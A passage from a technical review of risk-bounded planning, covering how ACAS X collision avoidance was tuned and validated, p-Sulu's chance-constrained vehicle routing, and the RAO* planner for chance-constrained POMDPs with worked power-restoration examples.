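| Disruptive alerts | −28% | Recorded, then simulated again |
| Reversals | −68% or −65% | Recorded, then simulated again |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | −53% | Recorded, then simulated again |
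| Strengthened alerts | +6% | Recorded, then simulated again |

The collision risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. The simulated encounters came from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. Both systems were tested with the same encounters, surveillance noise and model of pilot response, so the comparison is fair within the simulation.

The alert figures come from more than 100,000 real encounters that a TCAS monitoring programme recorded around 21 busy terminal areas. The paper's abstract and summary table give the reduction in all alerts as 59%, but its discussion of the last version gives 50%. The reductions for individual terminal areas range from 43% to 67%, which fits either figure. The paper is also inconsistent about reversals. The recordings may favour ACAS X somewhat. If the programme recorded mainly encounters in which TCAS had issued advice, the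 recordings would contain few cases where ACAS X would have alerted but TCAS did not.

Strengthened alerts became more common because ACAS X starts with the mildest advice predicted to be safe and strengthens it if necessary. Strictly, the increase violated the requirement to match TCAS on every measure. The designers accepted it, which seems reasonable given the gains elsewhere, but a written limit would have forced them to change either the system or the limit.

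### Parallel runways

Smith's thesis deals with aircraft that approach parallel runways side by side. These aircraft normally fly close together, and TCAS alerts so often that many pilots switch off its manoeuvre instructions during the approach. In one six-month period, 92.6% of the instructions recorded in the San Francisco area came during parallel approaches.

The settings that worked en route did not suit these approaches. Smith examined eight of the 46 design parameters, then tuned the five with the strongest effects. The only cost among the five was the cost of an alert, which rose by 50%. The other four determined which situations the logic treated as dangerous and how long it could keep alerting. He tested every design on 100,000 simulated approaches to runways 3,000 feet apart. The simulations included far more pilot errors than real traffic does, and they produced 1,429 near mid-air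 collisions when run without a collision avoidance system.

With the tuned settings there were two, a risk ratio of 0.0014, and the system alerted in 12.9% of the harmless approaches. TCAS left seven and alerted in 35.8%. Smith then returned one setting at a time to its en-route value:

| Setting returned to its en-route value | Risk ratio | Nuisance alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0014 | 12.9% |
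| Cost of an alert | 0.0014 | 20.5% |
| Time allowed for alerts at close range | 0.0070 | 10.7% |
| Width of the conflict zone | 0 | 51.6% |
| Height of the conflict zone | 0.0014 | 24.1% |
| Range at which slow-approach logic starts | 0 | 70.9% |

Two of the en-route values prevented every near mid-air collision in the simulation, where pilots always complied with the instructions. In practice these values might well have been more dangerous, because a pilot who gets an alert on seven out of ten harmless approaches will probably switch the instructions off. The penalty on alerts therefore also protects safety in a way that the risk ratio does not measure.

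Two other designs from the search show how little one can tell about risk from a cost. Both had the same alert cost and allowed the same time for alerts at close range. The first had a risk ratio of 0.0014 and the second 0.4486, which meant about 641 near mid-air collisions instead of two. The main difference was the height of the conflict zone, which was 4 feet in the first design and zero in the second, so the second hardly ever detected a conflict.

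To compare designs, Smith combined the two measures into a single score:

$$0.95\times\text{risk ratio}+0.05\times\text{nuisance alert rate}$$

This is again a penalty, but on measured risk. A reduction of 0.001 in the risk ratio offsets a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the nuisance alert rate. When Smith put 97.5% of the weight on risk, the search found a design with one fewer near mid-air collision and a nuisance alert rate of 17.0%, which he considered too high. With 80% on risk, it found a design with 10.3% nuisance alerts but eight near mid-air collisions, which he considered too dangerous. He kept the 95% weight because he preferred its results, a comparison that a designer who sets λ in advance cannot make.

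The tuned system also did better than TCAS on two sets of approaches that Smith had not used for tuning. Its risk ratio was 0.0011 on a set with many pilot errors and 0.0192 on one with only the usual deviations from course. The second ratio is about fourteen times the ratio on the tuning set, though it is uncertain because it is based on only three near mid-air collisions out of 156. A risk ratio depends on the set of encounters as well as the system, so a change in traffic can make it out of date. In Smith's worst-case tests, the alert came a second too late when the other aircraft turned towards the equipped one at 3 degrees per second.

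Having to tune again is a drawback, but Smith's automatic search required 120 evaluations, which compares well with the six years taken by a small revision of TCAS. A risk limit inside the planner would not remove the problem, because it would bound the probability of failure in the planner's own model, which would also be wrong if pilots or traffic changed. Simulation can include details that the planner's model leaves out, so it measures the risk of the whole system, but only for the encounters and pilots that someone has thought to simulate.

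### Asking experts about outcomes

Few people could say how heavily to penalize a reversal relative to an alert, but an aviation expert can judge which of two designs is better from their measured performance. Lepird based his method on such comparisons. His algorithm assumes that an expert's preference depends on a weighted sum of scores for the different measures, and that experts sometimes answer inconsistently. It starts with a rough guess at the weights, updates it by Bayesian inference after each comparison, and selects the next pair of designs to compare so as to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible.

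In a small test with two measures, Lepird first guessed a weight of 0.99 for near mid-air collisions and 0.01 for alerts. After an expert had compared some designs, the weights were 0.508 and 0.492. The method scores each measure relative to its own target, so the nearly equal weights do not mean that the expert thought an alert almost as bad as a near mid-air collision. They do suggest that the first guess gave alerts too little weight in the search. With the new weights, the search found designs that suited the expert better.

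Lepird then applied the method to the full system, with eight penalties and twelve measures. He showed five of the best designs to an international group that included the US Federal Aviation Administration, a European air traffic research programme, manufacturers and pilots' associations. The group wanted improvements in measures 3, 4 and 12, even if measures 1 and 2 had to get worse. The algorithm used the group's comparisons to raise the weight of measure 12 from 0.05 to 0.23 and roughly halve the combined weight of measures 1 and 2.

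In the next round of tuning, measures 3, 4 and 12 improved while 1 and 2 hardly changed. The sponsors were pleased with the balance. But the second round started from the results of the first, so some improvement was likely with any weights. Lepird acknowledges this and explains that a control run with the old weights would have taken too many resources. The evidence that the method captured the experts' wishes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved the designs.

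He also withheld the names of the twelve measures to avoid putting the sponsor's priorities on "public trial". Outsiders can see that the experts accepted a trade-off, but not whether it involved collisions. Eliciting preferences made the trade-off explicit to the participants, but passengers and the wider public still could not examine it.

### Validation and present use

ACAS X has since become an international standard, although Katz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TCAS was still the system regulators required. In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues expected certification to be difficult because an engineer may not be able to understand a computed table by reading it. Regulators would need confidence in the method that produced the table, as well as in simulations and flight tests.

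The published standard for ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, specifies 362 algorithms over 489 pages but leaves out the decision model and the reward function, as Stroeve points out in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. Manufacturers receive the finished tables as separate files. The standard therefore does not show the trade-offs, such as how many alerts the designers would accept to prevent one near mid-air collision.

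Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, is more concerned about the simulations. Designers tune the system on models of encounters, sensors and pilots, so errors in those models can bias the design. Regulators may miss those errors if they then test the system on similar models. Stroeve therefore argues that the final validation needs sufficiently independent methods.

Conventional studies mostly simulate each encounter without random errors and correct for altimeter errors afterwards. But an altimeter error can change or delay the instruction a pilot receives. That changes the pilot's manoeuvre, and may also change the instruction to the other aircraft, since the two systems coordinate. When Stroeve simulated these interactions directly, the probability of a near mid-air collision was often higher than the conventional estimate. Pilot performance had the largest effect, much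 larger than the difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa. Studies usually assume that pilots respond to a first instruction after five seconds. Those that allow for pilots ignoring their instructions have typically let only one of the two pilots do so.

These results cast doubt on the absolute risk ratio of ACAS X, which may well be higher than 1.48%. They do not overturn the 59% reduction, which compares two systems under the same assumptions. Accident records are unlikely to settle the question soon. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and the world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year. That is about one collision every nine years, so even a large improvement would take decades to show.

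## A vehicle route with a limit on the chance of failure

The engineers behind ACAS X simulated each version to find out how risky it was, then changed the penalties. With a chance constraint, the user instead starts by stating the largest acceptable probability of failure, and the planner looks for the best plan within that limit.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, by Masahiro Ono, Brian Williams and Lars Blackmore, presents the Probabilistic Sulu Planner, or p-Sulu. The planner finds routes for vehicles that wind and other disturbances push off course, and it keeps the chance of failure within set limits. In one example, an automated air taxi has to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts and spend some time over a scenic region on the way. The passengers set two separate limits, accepting a 1% chance that the flight misses one of these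 goals but only a 0.0001% chance that it enters a storm or a no-fly zone.

### Individual and joint limits

Chance constraints come from operations research. Charnes and Cooper introduced them in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) for planning over time under uncertainty, where the planner chooses the first decision and rules for later ones. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they showed that under certain conditions such a problem has an equivalent without random quantities, which ordinary optimisation methods can solve.

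A limit can apply to each constraint separately or to all of them together. Suppose a factory has to meet demand every month. An individual chance constraint might allow a 1% chance of a shortage in each month. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one shortage in a year could reach about 11%. A joint chance constraint could instead limit the chance of any shortage during the year to 1%. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied when joint constraints also have a deterministic equivalent.

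A limit on execution risk is a joint constraint because it covers the whole run. Each of p-Sulu's limits is also a joint constraint over all the steps it applies to.

### Dividing the limit among the steps

A joint limit is hard to check directly. The vehicle's positions at different steps depend on each other, and no formula gives the probability that all of them lie in the safe region. p-Sulu avoids the calculation with Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability of any failure by the sum of the separate probabilities:

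$$P(\text{failure at some step})\le\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\text{failure at step } i)$$

The planner can therefore give each step $i$ a share $\delta_i$ of the limit. If every step stays within its share and the shares add up to at most Δ, the whole route stays within Δ.

With a limit of 1% and ten steps, for example, each step could have a share of 0.1%. If the steps fail independently, the route's true risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.996%, so the bound is nearly exact. If no two steps can fail in the same run, the true risk is exactly 1%. But if a gust that causes one step to fail makes every step fail, the true risk is only 0.1%. The plan is then far too cautious, since the user was willing to accept ten times that risk. In general, if $N$ steps have equal shares and always fail together, the true risk is only $1/N$ of the limit.

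Each share then becomes a distance. p-Sulu assumes that errors in position have a Gaussian distribution, so if the standard deviation towards a wall is σ, the planned route has to stay at least this far from it:

$$m(\delta)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The margin is 3.09σ for a share of 0.1% and 2.33σ for a share of 1%. The planner can now ignore the randomness and look for the best route outside these margins.

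### Moving risk to where it is useful

Equal shares can waste most of the limit even if the failures do not overlap. A vehicle in open country has almost no chance of hitting anything, so a step there leaves its share unused. Ono and colleagues compare the planner to a racing driver with a 0.1% limit on the chance of a crash. Cutting a corner saves time but driving close to the wall on a straight does not, so a good driver keeps the risk for the corners.

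Ono and Williams, in *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2008), turned this idea into a two-stage method. The upper stage divides the risk and the lower stage finds the best controls for that division. An iterative search of this kind can run as follows:

1. Give every step an equal share and find the cheapest route.
2. Compute the risk that each step of this route actually carries.
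3. Take back most of the risk that steps in the open leave unused, and divide it among the steps where the route presses against its margin.
4. Find the cheapest route for the new shares, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

Suppose σ is 1 metre and two of the ten steps pass the corner of a building. With shares of 0.1%, both have to stay 3.09 metres away. If the other eight steps are always more than 3.72 metres from any obstacle, their actual risks are below 0.01%, so the planner can cut their shares to 0.01%. That frees 0.72%, which raises the share of each corner step to 0.46% and reduces its margin to 2.60 metres. The shares still add up to 1%. The old route still satisfies the new shares, so the next route can't be worse than the old one.

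Equal increases in a step's share of the risk shorten its margin by less and less. Raising the share from 0.1% to 0.2% shortens the margin by 0.21σ, but raising it from 0.2% to 0.3% shortens it by only 0.13σ. Because of this, choosing the shares and the controls together is a convex problem if there are no obstacles and the limit is at most 50%, so a solver can't get stuck at a false optimum. p-Sulu solves this problem directly.

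Obstacles make the problem harder because the vehicle has to pass on one side or another. To avoid a rectangle, it must be beyond at least one of the four sides at every step, which gives 4¹⁰, or more than a million, combinations over ten steps. p-Sulu makes these choices one at a time and drops a partial set once it can't lead to a better route than the best one found so far. To check this quickly, it temporarily gives every step the full limit on the chance of failure. This allows too much risk in total, so the resulting route is at least as good as any permitted route with the same choices. If even that route is no better than the best one found so far, p-Sulu can discard every route that includes those choices.

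### Planning with samples

The margin formula requires Gaussian errors. If a vehicle might be in either of two corridors, the belief about its position has two peaks, and a single Gaussian describes it badly. *Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation* (Blackmore, 2010) presents a method for such cases that draws random samples, or particles, each of which fixes a starting position and every later disturbance. The planner can compute where each particle would go under any choice of controls. It then looks for the controls that minimize the objective while letting no more than the permitted fraction of particles fail.

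This method doesn't need Boole's inequality, because the planner counts a particle that fails several times as one failure. The approximation approaches the exact problem as the number of particles grows, but with few particles, the planner can fit its route to the gaps between them.

Ono and colleagues compared the methods on a vehicle that had ten steps to get around a square obstacle. They placed the obstacle at random 100 times, set the limit at 1%, and estimated the true risk of each route from a million simulated runs. The table gives the averages, with cost as a measure of control effort:

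| Method | Measured risk | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares, with feedback | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Optimised shares, no feedback | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25.0 s |
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| Particle control, 100 particles | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

Giving each step an equal share of the permitted risk used only about a forty-fifth of it. Optimising the shares reduced the cost by 7 to 8%, but took 60 to 130 times as long. The measured risk of 0.95% shows that overlap between failures wasted little of the limit here, so most of the waste with equal shares came from giving risk to steps that did not need it.

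Particle control had the lowest cost only because its routes broke the limit. If the planner had chosen a route with a 12.4% risk before drawing the particles, the chance that at most one of the 100 would fail would have been less than 1 in 30,000. It found such routes because it chose them after drawing the particles. More particles would help, but with 300 the method took 4,596 seconds on one version of the problem, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory. With a limit of 0.01%, the planner would need at least 10,000 particles before it could allow even one to fail.

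### The limit compared with a penalty

The same obstacle gave Ono and colleagues a test of the usual design. They built a planner that minimised control effort plus a penalty for every step inside the obstacle. This planner used a simpler model of the vehicle and a grid of 100 by 100 positions, so its costs are not comparable with those above, but its risks show how a fixed penalty behaves when the surroundings change:

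| Penalty | Lowest risk | Average risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.15% |

With a penalty of 10, the planner routed the vehicle around the obstacle for some obstacle positions and straight through it for others. Even with a penalty of 100, changing only the obstacle's position made the risk vary by a factor of more than 13. The chance-constrained planner kept the risk close to 1% without any tuning.

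### Air taxis and a cargo spacecraft

The full p-Sulu planner also chooses when to reach each goal. In a test with two waypoints, Ono and colleagues limited the collision risk to 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, and measured risks of 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%. Each plan took 80 to 88 seconds to compute. The planner's predecessor, Sulu, ignores uncertainty and plans routes that touch the obstacles. Its route had a 94.1% risk of collision.

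In an indoor test, the vehicle could go through a narrow gap or take a detour. With a 10% limit on the chance of failure, the planner chose the gap, at a cost of 1.21. With a 1% limit it took the detour, and the cost tripled to 3.64. Tightening the limit to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84. The three plans took between 13 and 85 seconds. A user who saw these figures might well choose the 0.1% limit, because once the vehicle takes the detour, a stricter limit adds little to the cost.

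Ono and colleagues then planned three air-taxi flights and the approach of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the H-II Transfer Vehicle, to the International Space Station:

| Requirement | Risk limit | Measured risk, p-Sulu | Measured risk, Sulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air taxi uses the right runways | 10% | 9.1–9.2% | 99.6–99.9% |
| Air taxi visits the scenic regions | 10% | 7.7–8.6% | 60–81% |
| Air taxi avoids no-fly zones | 0.01% | 0.0026–0.0028% | 23–37% |
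| Spacecraft stays where its laser navigation works | 0.5% | 0.24% | 92% |
| Spacecraft reaches its holding points in turn | 0.5% | 0.29% | about 100% |

The air-taxi routes cost 11.5 to 13.6% more than Sulu's and took 1 to 6.5 minutes to plan. That planning time is acceptable before take-off but slow if a storm moves during the flight. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, while extra waypoints made little difference to it.

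Ono and colleagues expect Boole's inequality to waste little of the allowed risk in practice, since a collision at one step does not usually imply another. In the last three rows of the table, however, the routes used only about a quarter of the limit for no-fly zones and about half of the limits for the spacecraft. Overlapping failures may explain part of this, because a vehicle that has drifted off course tends to stay off course for a while. All the limits still held, so the approximation made the routes somewhat less efficient but did not make them unsafe.

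p-Sulu took 11.4 seconds to plan the spacecraft's route, which needed only 0.2% more fuel than Sulu's. A conventional approach up the middle of the permitted corridor had a risk below one in a million for each requirement. p-Sulu's route had risks of 0.24% and 0.29%, and used about 12 kg less fuel than the conventional approach, on a craft of 16,500 kg. Few mission controllers would want that trade so close to a crewed station, even though failure here means missing a holding point or leaving the navigation zone, not necessarily a collision. Both risks were within the 0.5% limits, which Ono and colleagues had added themselves.

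### What the guarantee assumes

p-Sulu guarantees the limit only within its model, in which the vehicle's motion is linear and the planner knows the size of the disturbances. Small errors in that size matter a great deal. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the model's, a step with a share of 0.1% has a real risk of about 0.5%. With a share of 0.001%, the real risk would be about 19 times too high. The strictest limits are therefore the ones that depend most on an accurate model of rare events.

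The planner also checks the route only at its time steps, so a route that is safe at two successive steps can cut the corner of an obstacle between them. The air-taxi model uses steps of one minute and speeds of up to 250 metres per second, so the vehicle could cover 15 kilometres between checks. Larger safety margins can correct this.

p-Sulu does allow for some correction during the journey. Before departure, it fixes a rule that steers the vehicle back towards the planned route in proportion to its error:

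$$u_t=\bar u_t+K_t\,(x_t-\bar x_t)$$

Here $\bar u_t$ and $\bar x_t$ are the planned control and position, $x_t$ is the actual position, and the gain $K_t$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction keeps errors from building up, so the planner can use smaller margins. A large error might require more thrust than the engine can produce, and the planner reserves part of the risk limit for that case. The rule assumes the vehicle can observe its actual position.

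Vitus and Tomlin dropped that assumption in *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control* (2011), before the full account of p-Sulu appeared. Their vehicle receives only noisy measurements, and each control depends on all the measurements so far. They also let the planner choose the gains, which p-Sulu takes as given. The planner can then reduce uncertainty in the direction that matters, such as vertically in a low passage, and accept more in other directions.

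Choosing gains and risk shares together is hard because each margin is the product of a factor that depends on the share and a standard deviation that depends on the gains. Vitus and Tomlin therefore fix the shares and optimise the gains, then fix the gains and optimise the shares. Each step is a convex problem, but alternating between them may miss the best combination.

In the test, a vehicle with a 15% risk limit could take a long upper route or a short lower one. With a standard controller, it had to take the upper route because its vertical position was too uncertain for the lower one, and the objective value was 0.184 (lower is better). Optimising the gains with equal shares of risk reduced this to 0.146, and optimising the shares as well reduced it to 0.116. An older method, which kept a whole ellipsoid of likely positions inside the safe region, had an objective value of 0.186 and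 a risk of only 0.4%.

In both designs, the planner chooses the intended route and divides the risk before the vehicle moves. The vehicle uses measurements to adjust how hard it steers, but it can't use them to switch to the other route. The limit applies to the risk as assessed at the start. If a strong gust leaves the vehicle beside an obstacle halfway through, its remaining risk may be far above the limit even though the original plan was within it.

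## Power restoration and science agents that update their risk as they observe

Santana and colleagues introduced the planner RAO* in 2016. Unlike p-Sulu, which produces a single route, RAO* produces a branching policy that gives the next action for each observation the agent might receive. A single limit on execution risk covers all the branches together.

The name stands for Risk-bounded AO*, after AO*, an older search method for problems in which the agent's choices alternate with random outcomes. In his doctoral thesis, *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, Santana explains that he limits risk instead of minimising it because minimum-risk agents are too conservative. For example, a rover that only minimised its risk might never leave its lander.

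### A power network and a rover with a deadline

Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on two planning problems, power supply restoration and autonomous science agents.

When a power line develops a fault, the circuit breaker that feeds it opens and cuts off every customer beyond it. An operator can reconnect most of them by opening the switches around the faulty line and closing others, so that power arrives by another route. But the sensors may not show which line is faulty. If the operator connects power to a faulty line, another breaker opens and more customers lose power. One rural network from the standard benchmark has 26 lines, each of which may be faulty or sound, so there are about 67 million possible combinations before counting switch positions.

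A science agent must choose which observations to make with limited time and energy. Suppose a rover has ten hours to explore two sites and return to a relay point. Each site takes four hours with probability 0.8 and seven hours with probability 0.2. If the rover commits to both sites in advance, it will be late unless both are quick, so its risk of being late is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If it visits the second site only when the first was quick, the risk is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. Under a 20% risk limit, a fixed plan can include only one site, while a policy that waits to see how long the first site takes visits 1.8 sites on average.

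Santana and colleagues concluded that RAO* was useful in both domains. RAO* suits these problems well because the agent learns a lot as it acts and can often still change its plan.

### Execution risk one step at a time

To compare branching policies, the planner has to work out how the risk of each branch contributes to the total. Let $r(b)$ be the probability, under belief $b$, that the agent is in the failure set now. There are two ways for a run to fail from here. Either the agent is already in the failure set, or it is safe now and fails later. The second has probability $1-r(b)$ times the average onward risk over the next observations:

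$$F^{\pi}(b)=r(b)+\big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_{o}\tilde P(o)\,F^{\pi}(\tilde b_{o})$$

At the last step there is no onward risk, so $F^{\pi}(b)=r(b)$. The planner can start there and work back to the present.

Suppose a network operator is about to close a switch, with a 2% risk of connecting power to a faulty line. A fault detector then gives a good reading with probability 90% or a bad one with probability 10%. The risk from the remaining steps is 1% after a good reading and 20% after a bad one, which averages to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. The execution risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 4.84%.

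The tildes in the formula mean that the probabilities assume the agent has been safe so far. The planner removes the failed states from the belief before predicting the next step:

$$\tilde b_{o}(s')\propto Z(s',a,o)\sum_{s\notin\mathcal{F}}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

This is the ordinary belief update, except that the sum leaves out the failure set. In *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, Majid Khonji, Ashkan Jasour and Brian Williams justify the omission by noting that in their model the agent cannot act after a failure, so if it is still acting, none of its past states were failures.

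Without this step, the recursion can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example of a machine that may have a hidden fault, one safe step shows there is no fault, so the onward risk is zero. A planner that kept the original belief would add a new 10% risk at every step and calculate a total risk of 65% instead of 10%.

The error can also be an underestimate. Suppose a drone is equally likely to be on either of two paths, one of which crosses a no-fly zone at the first step and the other at the second. The drone is certain to cross a zone, so its execution risk is 1. If it is still safe after the first step, it must be on the second path. A planner that ignored this would calculate the risk as 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

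Earlier work on constrained POMDPs usually enforced such limits by capping the expected number of violations, which equals the execution risk only if the run stops at the first violation. Santana and colleagues present their derivation as an improvement on this approach.

When a run can continue after a failure, the planner must track two beliefs, the ordinary one to predict rewards and the safe one to predict risk. The two can give different probabilities for the same observation.

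### Searching within the limit

With five actions and four observations, the number of possible action histories grows from about 17 million over six steps to 2.7 trillion over ten. RAO* avoids most of them by estimating the reward still to come and the risk.

Both estimates have to be optimistic. If the reward estimate is too low, the planner might dismiss the best policy without examining it, and if the risk estimate is too high, it might discard a branch that the limit allows. A simple lower bound on the risk from a belief is $r(b)$, since later steps can only add to it. A planner can often get a tighter bound by assuming the agent will see the state from the next step on, because better information can't raise the lowest achievable risk.

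The search then runs roughly as follows:

1. Find the partial policy with the highest estimated reward.
2. Pick a belief where that policy does not yet have an action, and work out the possible actions, observations and next beliefs.
3. Discard any action whose lowest possible risk exceeds the limit at that belief.
4. Update the estimates back to the start, and repeat until the best policy is complete.

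The third step needs a limit for each belief, although the user gives only one for the whole run. RAO* passes the original limit down the tree. It subtracts the risk that the agent has to take now and assumes that every other branch will turn out as safe as its lower bound $h$ allows. What remains is the limit for the branch in question:

$$\Delta_{o}=\frac{1}{\tilde P(o)}\left(\frac{\Delta-r(b)}{1-r(b)}-\sum_{o'\neq o}\tilde P(o')\,h(\tilde b_{o'})\right)$$

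Suppose the network operator's risk limit is 5%. After a good reading, restoring power carefully reconnects 1,000 customers with a 1% risk, and restoring it more quickly reconnects 1,100 with a 2.5% risk. After a bad reading, the operator can stop, with no further risk, or continue and reconnect 1,000 customers with a 20% risk.

The first switch uses 2% of the limit, so the average onward risk can be at most (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98, or 3.06%. If the good branch carries at least a 1% risk, the limit after a bad reading is (0.0306 − 0.9 × 0.01) / 0.1, or 21.6%. Continuing passes that test. After a good reading, the limit is 3.4%, because the operator might stop after a bad one, so the quick method passes too. But the two do not fit within the limit together:

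| After a good reading | After a bad reading | Average customers reconnected | Execution risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Continue | 1,090 | 6.2% |
| Careful | Continue | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Quick | Stop | 990 | 4.2% |
| Careful | Stop | 900 | 2.9% |

(The averages assume that the first switch is safe and ignore customers lost to later failures.) The best permitted policy is to work carefully after a good reading and continue after a bad one. Every action in the table passed the pruning test on its own, so the planner can find this policy only by checking combinations of actions. An action that fails the test cannot belong to a permitted policy, but one that passes may still break the limit. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* criticises RAO* for needing these further checks.

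Pruning is more effective when the limit is tight. With an initial limit of 4%, the limit would fall to 11.4% after a bad reading and to 2.3% after a good one. The planner would discard both risky actions at once, leaving only the policy in the last row.

### What RAO* leaves out

RAO* works with discrete models and a fixed number of steps. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* treats infinite runs, but it guarantees a minimum total payoff instead of limiting visits to forbidden states. Chance-constrained POMDPs of the kind RAO* solves also assume that every action takes the same time. Khonji and Khalifa dropped this assumption in their later model, which suits a power network better because a crew may need an hour to do what a remote switch does in a second.

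RAO* considers only deterministic policies. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* reports that Santana and colleagues themselves noted that random policies are more powerful. In the table, an operator who always used the quick method and randomly continued after about 41% of bad readings would reconnect 1,031 customers on average at a risk of exactly 5%. The best deterministic policy reconnects 1,000, and few network managers would give up its predictability to reconnect 31 more.

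More worryingly, Khonji and colleagues write that one can construct a case in which a permitted policy exists for the full number of steps but RAO* reports that there is none. This seems to conflict with the claim that RAO* finds optimal policies. The network example suggests how a search could make this mistake. If it kept only the highest-reward action after each reading, it would be left with the policy in the first row, find that its risk was 6.2%, and reject the first switch altogether. Users should therefore be cautious about treating a report of "infeasible" as proof that no safe plan exists.

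Their definition of a policy lets the agent stop early, because the most rewarding actions may use up the whole risk limit before the last step. This is reasonable if the agent always has a safe way to stop. An underwater glider can change its buoyancy and float to the surface, but a car in the middle of a junction may have no safe way to stop.

### Why the limit makes planning harder

A planner can choose the best action after each reading separately unless there is a risk limit, which makes the choices share one allowance, as the quick method and the decision to continue do in the table. According to *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018), which deals with agents that can see the state, this dependence is why earlier solvers either needed strong heuristics or could handle only relatively small problems, with up to millions of states.

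Khonji and colleagues proved that finding the best deterministic policy within a risk limit is NP-hard, even if the agent has only two steps and sees the state perfectly. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Ordinary POMDPs are also NP-hard in general, but for any fixed number of steps a standard search can solve them in polynomial time.

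The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each item becomes a state the agent might reach after its first step. In that state, the agent can either do nothing or take an action with a reward matching the item's value and a risk matching its weight. The actions taken under the best policy then correspond to the items the hiker should pack. With two actions available after each reading, there are four combinations to check for two possible readings and about a million billion for fifty.

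The same paper shows that a planner can get close to the best policy much faster. Khonji and colleagues first unroll the recursion into a sum. In the network example, the total is 0.02 for the first switch, plus 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.01 for the good branch and 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.20 for the bad one. Each term depends on one history and does not change when the policy chooses differently elsewhere. The risk limit is therefore a limit on a simple sum, which an integer program can handle.

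Their approximation algorithm fills a table with the lowest risk at which each part of the tree can reach each total reward. There may be too many possible totals, so the algorithm first rounds the rewards. With the accuracy parameter ε set to 0.05, the resulting policy earns at least 95% of the highest reward achievable within the risk limit. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of histories and with 1/ε. Because the algorithm rounds only the rewards, the policy still meets the risk limit.

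The result holds only for a fixed number of steps. Each further step multiplies the number of histories, by 20 with five actions and four observations. Khonji and colleagues point out that many practical plans are short, such as those of a self-driving car, which cover no more than ten seconds. In *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Jasour and colleagues model traffic as a CC-POMDP with one controlled vehicle and several others, each of which can choose among several manoeuvres.

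### The average over future observations

Andrey Zhitnikov and Vadim Indelman, who criticised RAO*'s pruning test, also have a more fundamental objection to chance constraints. A limit on execution risk averages over everything the agent might observe later, so it does not account for how the risk differs from one observation to another.

In the network example, the careful policy that continues after a bad reading has an execution risk of 4.84%, within the limit of 5%. But one time in ten the operator will get a bad reading and then continue with a 20% risk of failure. A policy with an onward risk of 2.9% after either reading would have the same execution risk, so the two policies count as equally safe under the constraint.

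This may be exactly right for an electricity company that restores power hundreds of times a year, because the company is accountable for its total number of mistakes, which the 4.84% figure predicts. But for an engineer who has just seen the bad reading, the risk is now 20%, and stopping would remove all of it. Continuing after bad readings accounts for two-fifths of the policy's total risk and a tenth of the customers it reconnects. The policy is chosen only because it beats the next best one by 10 customers in 1,000.

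Zhitnikov and Indelman accept that RAO* partly meets the objection, because it enforces a limit from every belief at which the agent still has to act. How much this helps depends on the limits. The planner passed a limit of 21.6% down to the bad reading, which allows the operator to continue. A fresh limit of 5% at every belief would forbid continuing, and an operator who replanned with that limit after a bad reading would abandon the original plan. Even a fresh limit would average over later observations. If a belief leads to a 1% risk nine times in ten and a 40% risk otherwise, its average risk is 4.9%, which is within the 5% limit.

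### Requiring safe beliefs

Their alternative applies to the beliefs themselves. The designer chooses a threshold δ, the lowest acceptable probability of being in a safe state at any one time, and a tolerance ε, the share of possible futures in which the agent's belief may fall below that threshold:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\,P(s_t\ \text{is safe}\mid b_t)\ge\delta\ \text{ for every } t=0,\dots,L\,\right]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

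The outer probability is over the observations the agent might receive in the next $L$ steps, and the inner one is over the hidden state given those observations.

To apply this to the network, suppose one step follows the reading, so the onward risks of 1% and 20% are the probabilities of an unsafe state at that step. With δ = 0.95, the initial belief passes, with a 98% probability of a safe state. The belief after a good reading also passes, at 99%, but the belief after a bad reading fails. Zhitnikov and Indelman use ordinary beliefs, which still include the chance that the first switch already caused a failure. If every such failure produces a bad reading, the chance of a good reading is 0.98 × 0.9, or 88.2%. The policy therefore fails the test if ε is 0.05 and passes if ε is 0.15. A policy that stopped after every bad reading would do better, provided stopping left the network in a safe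 state.

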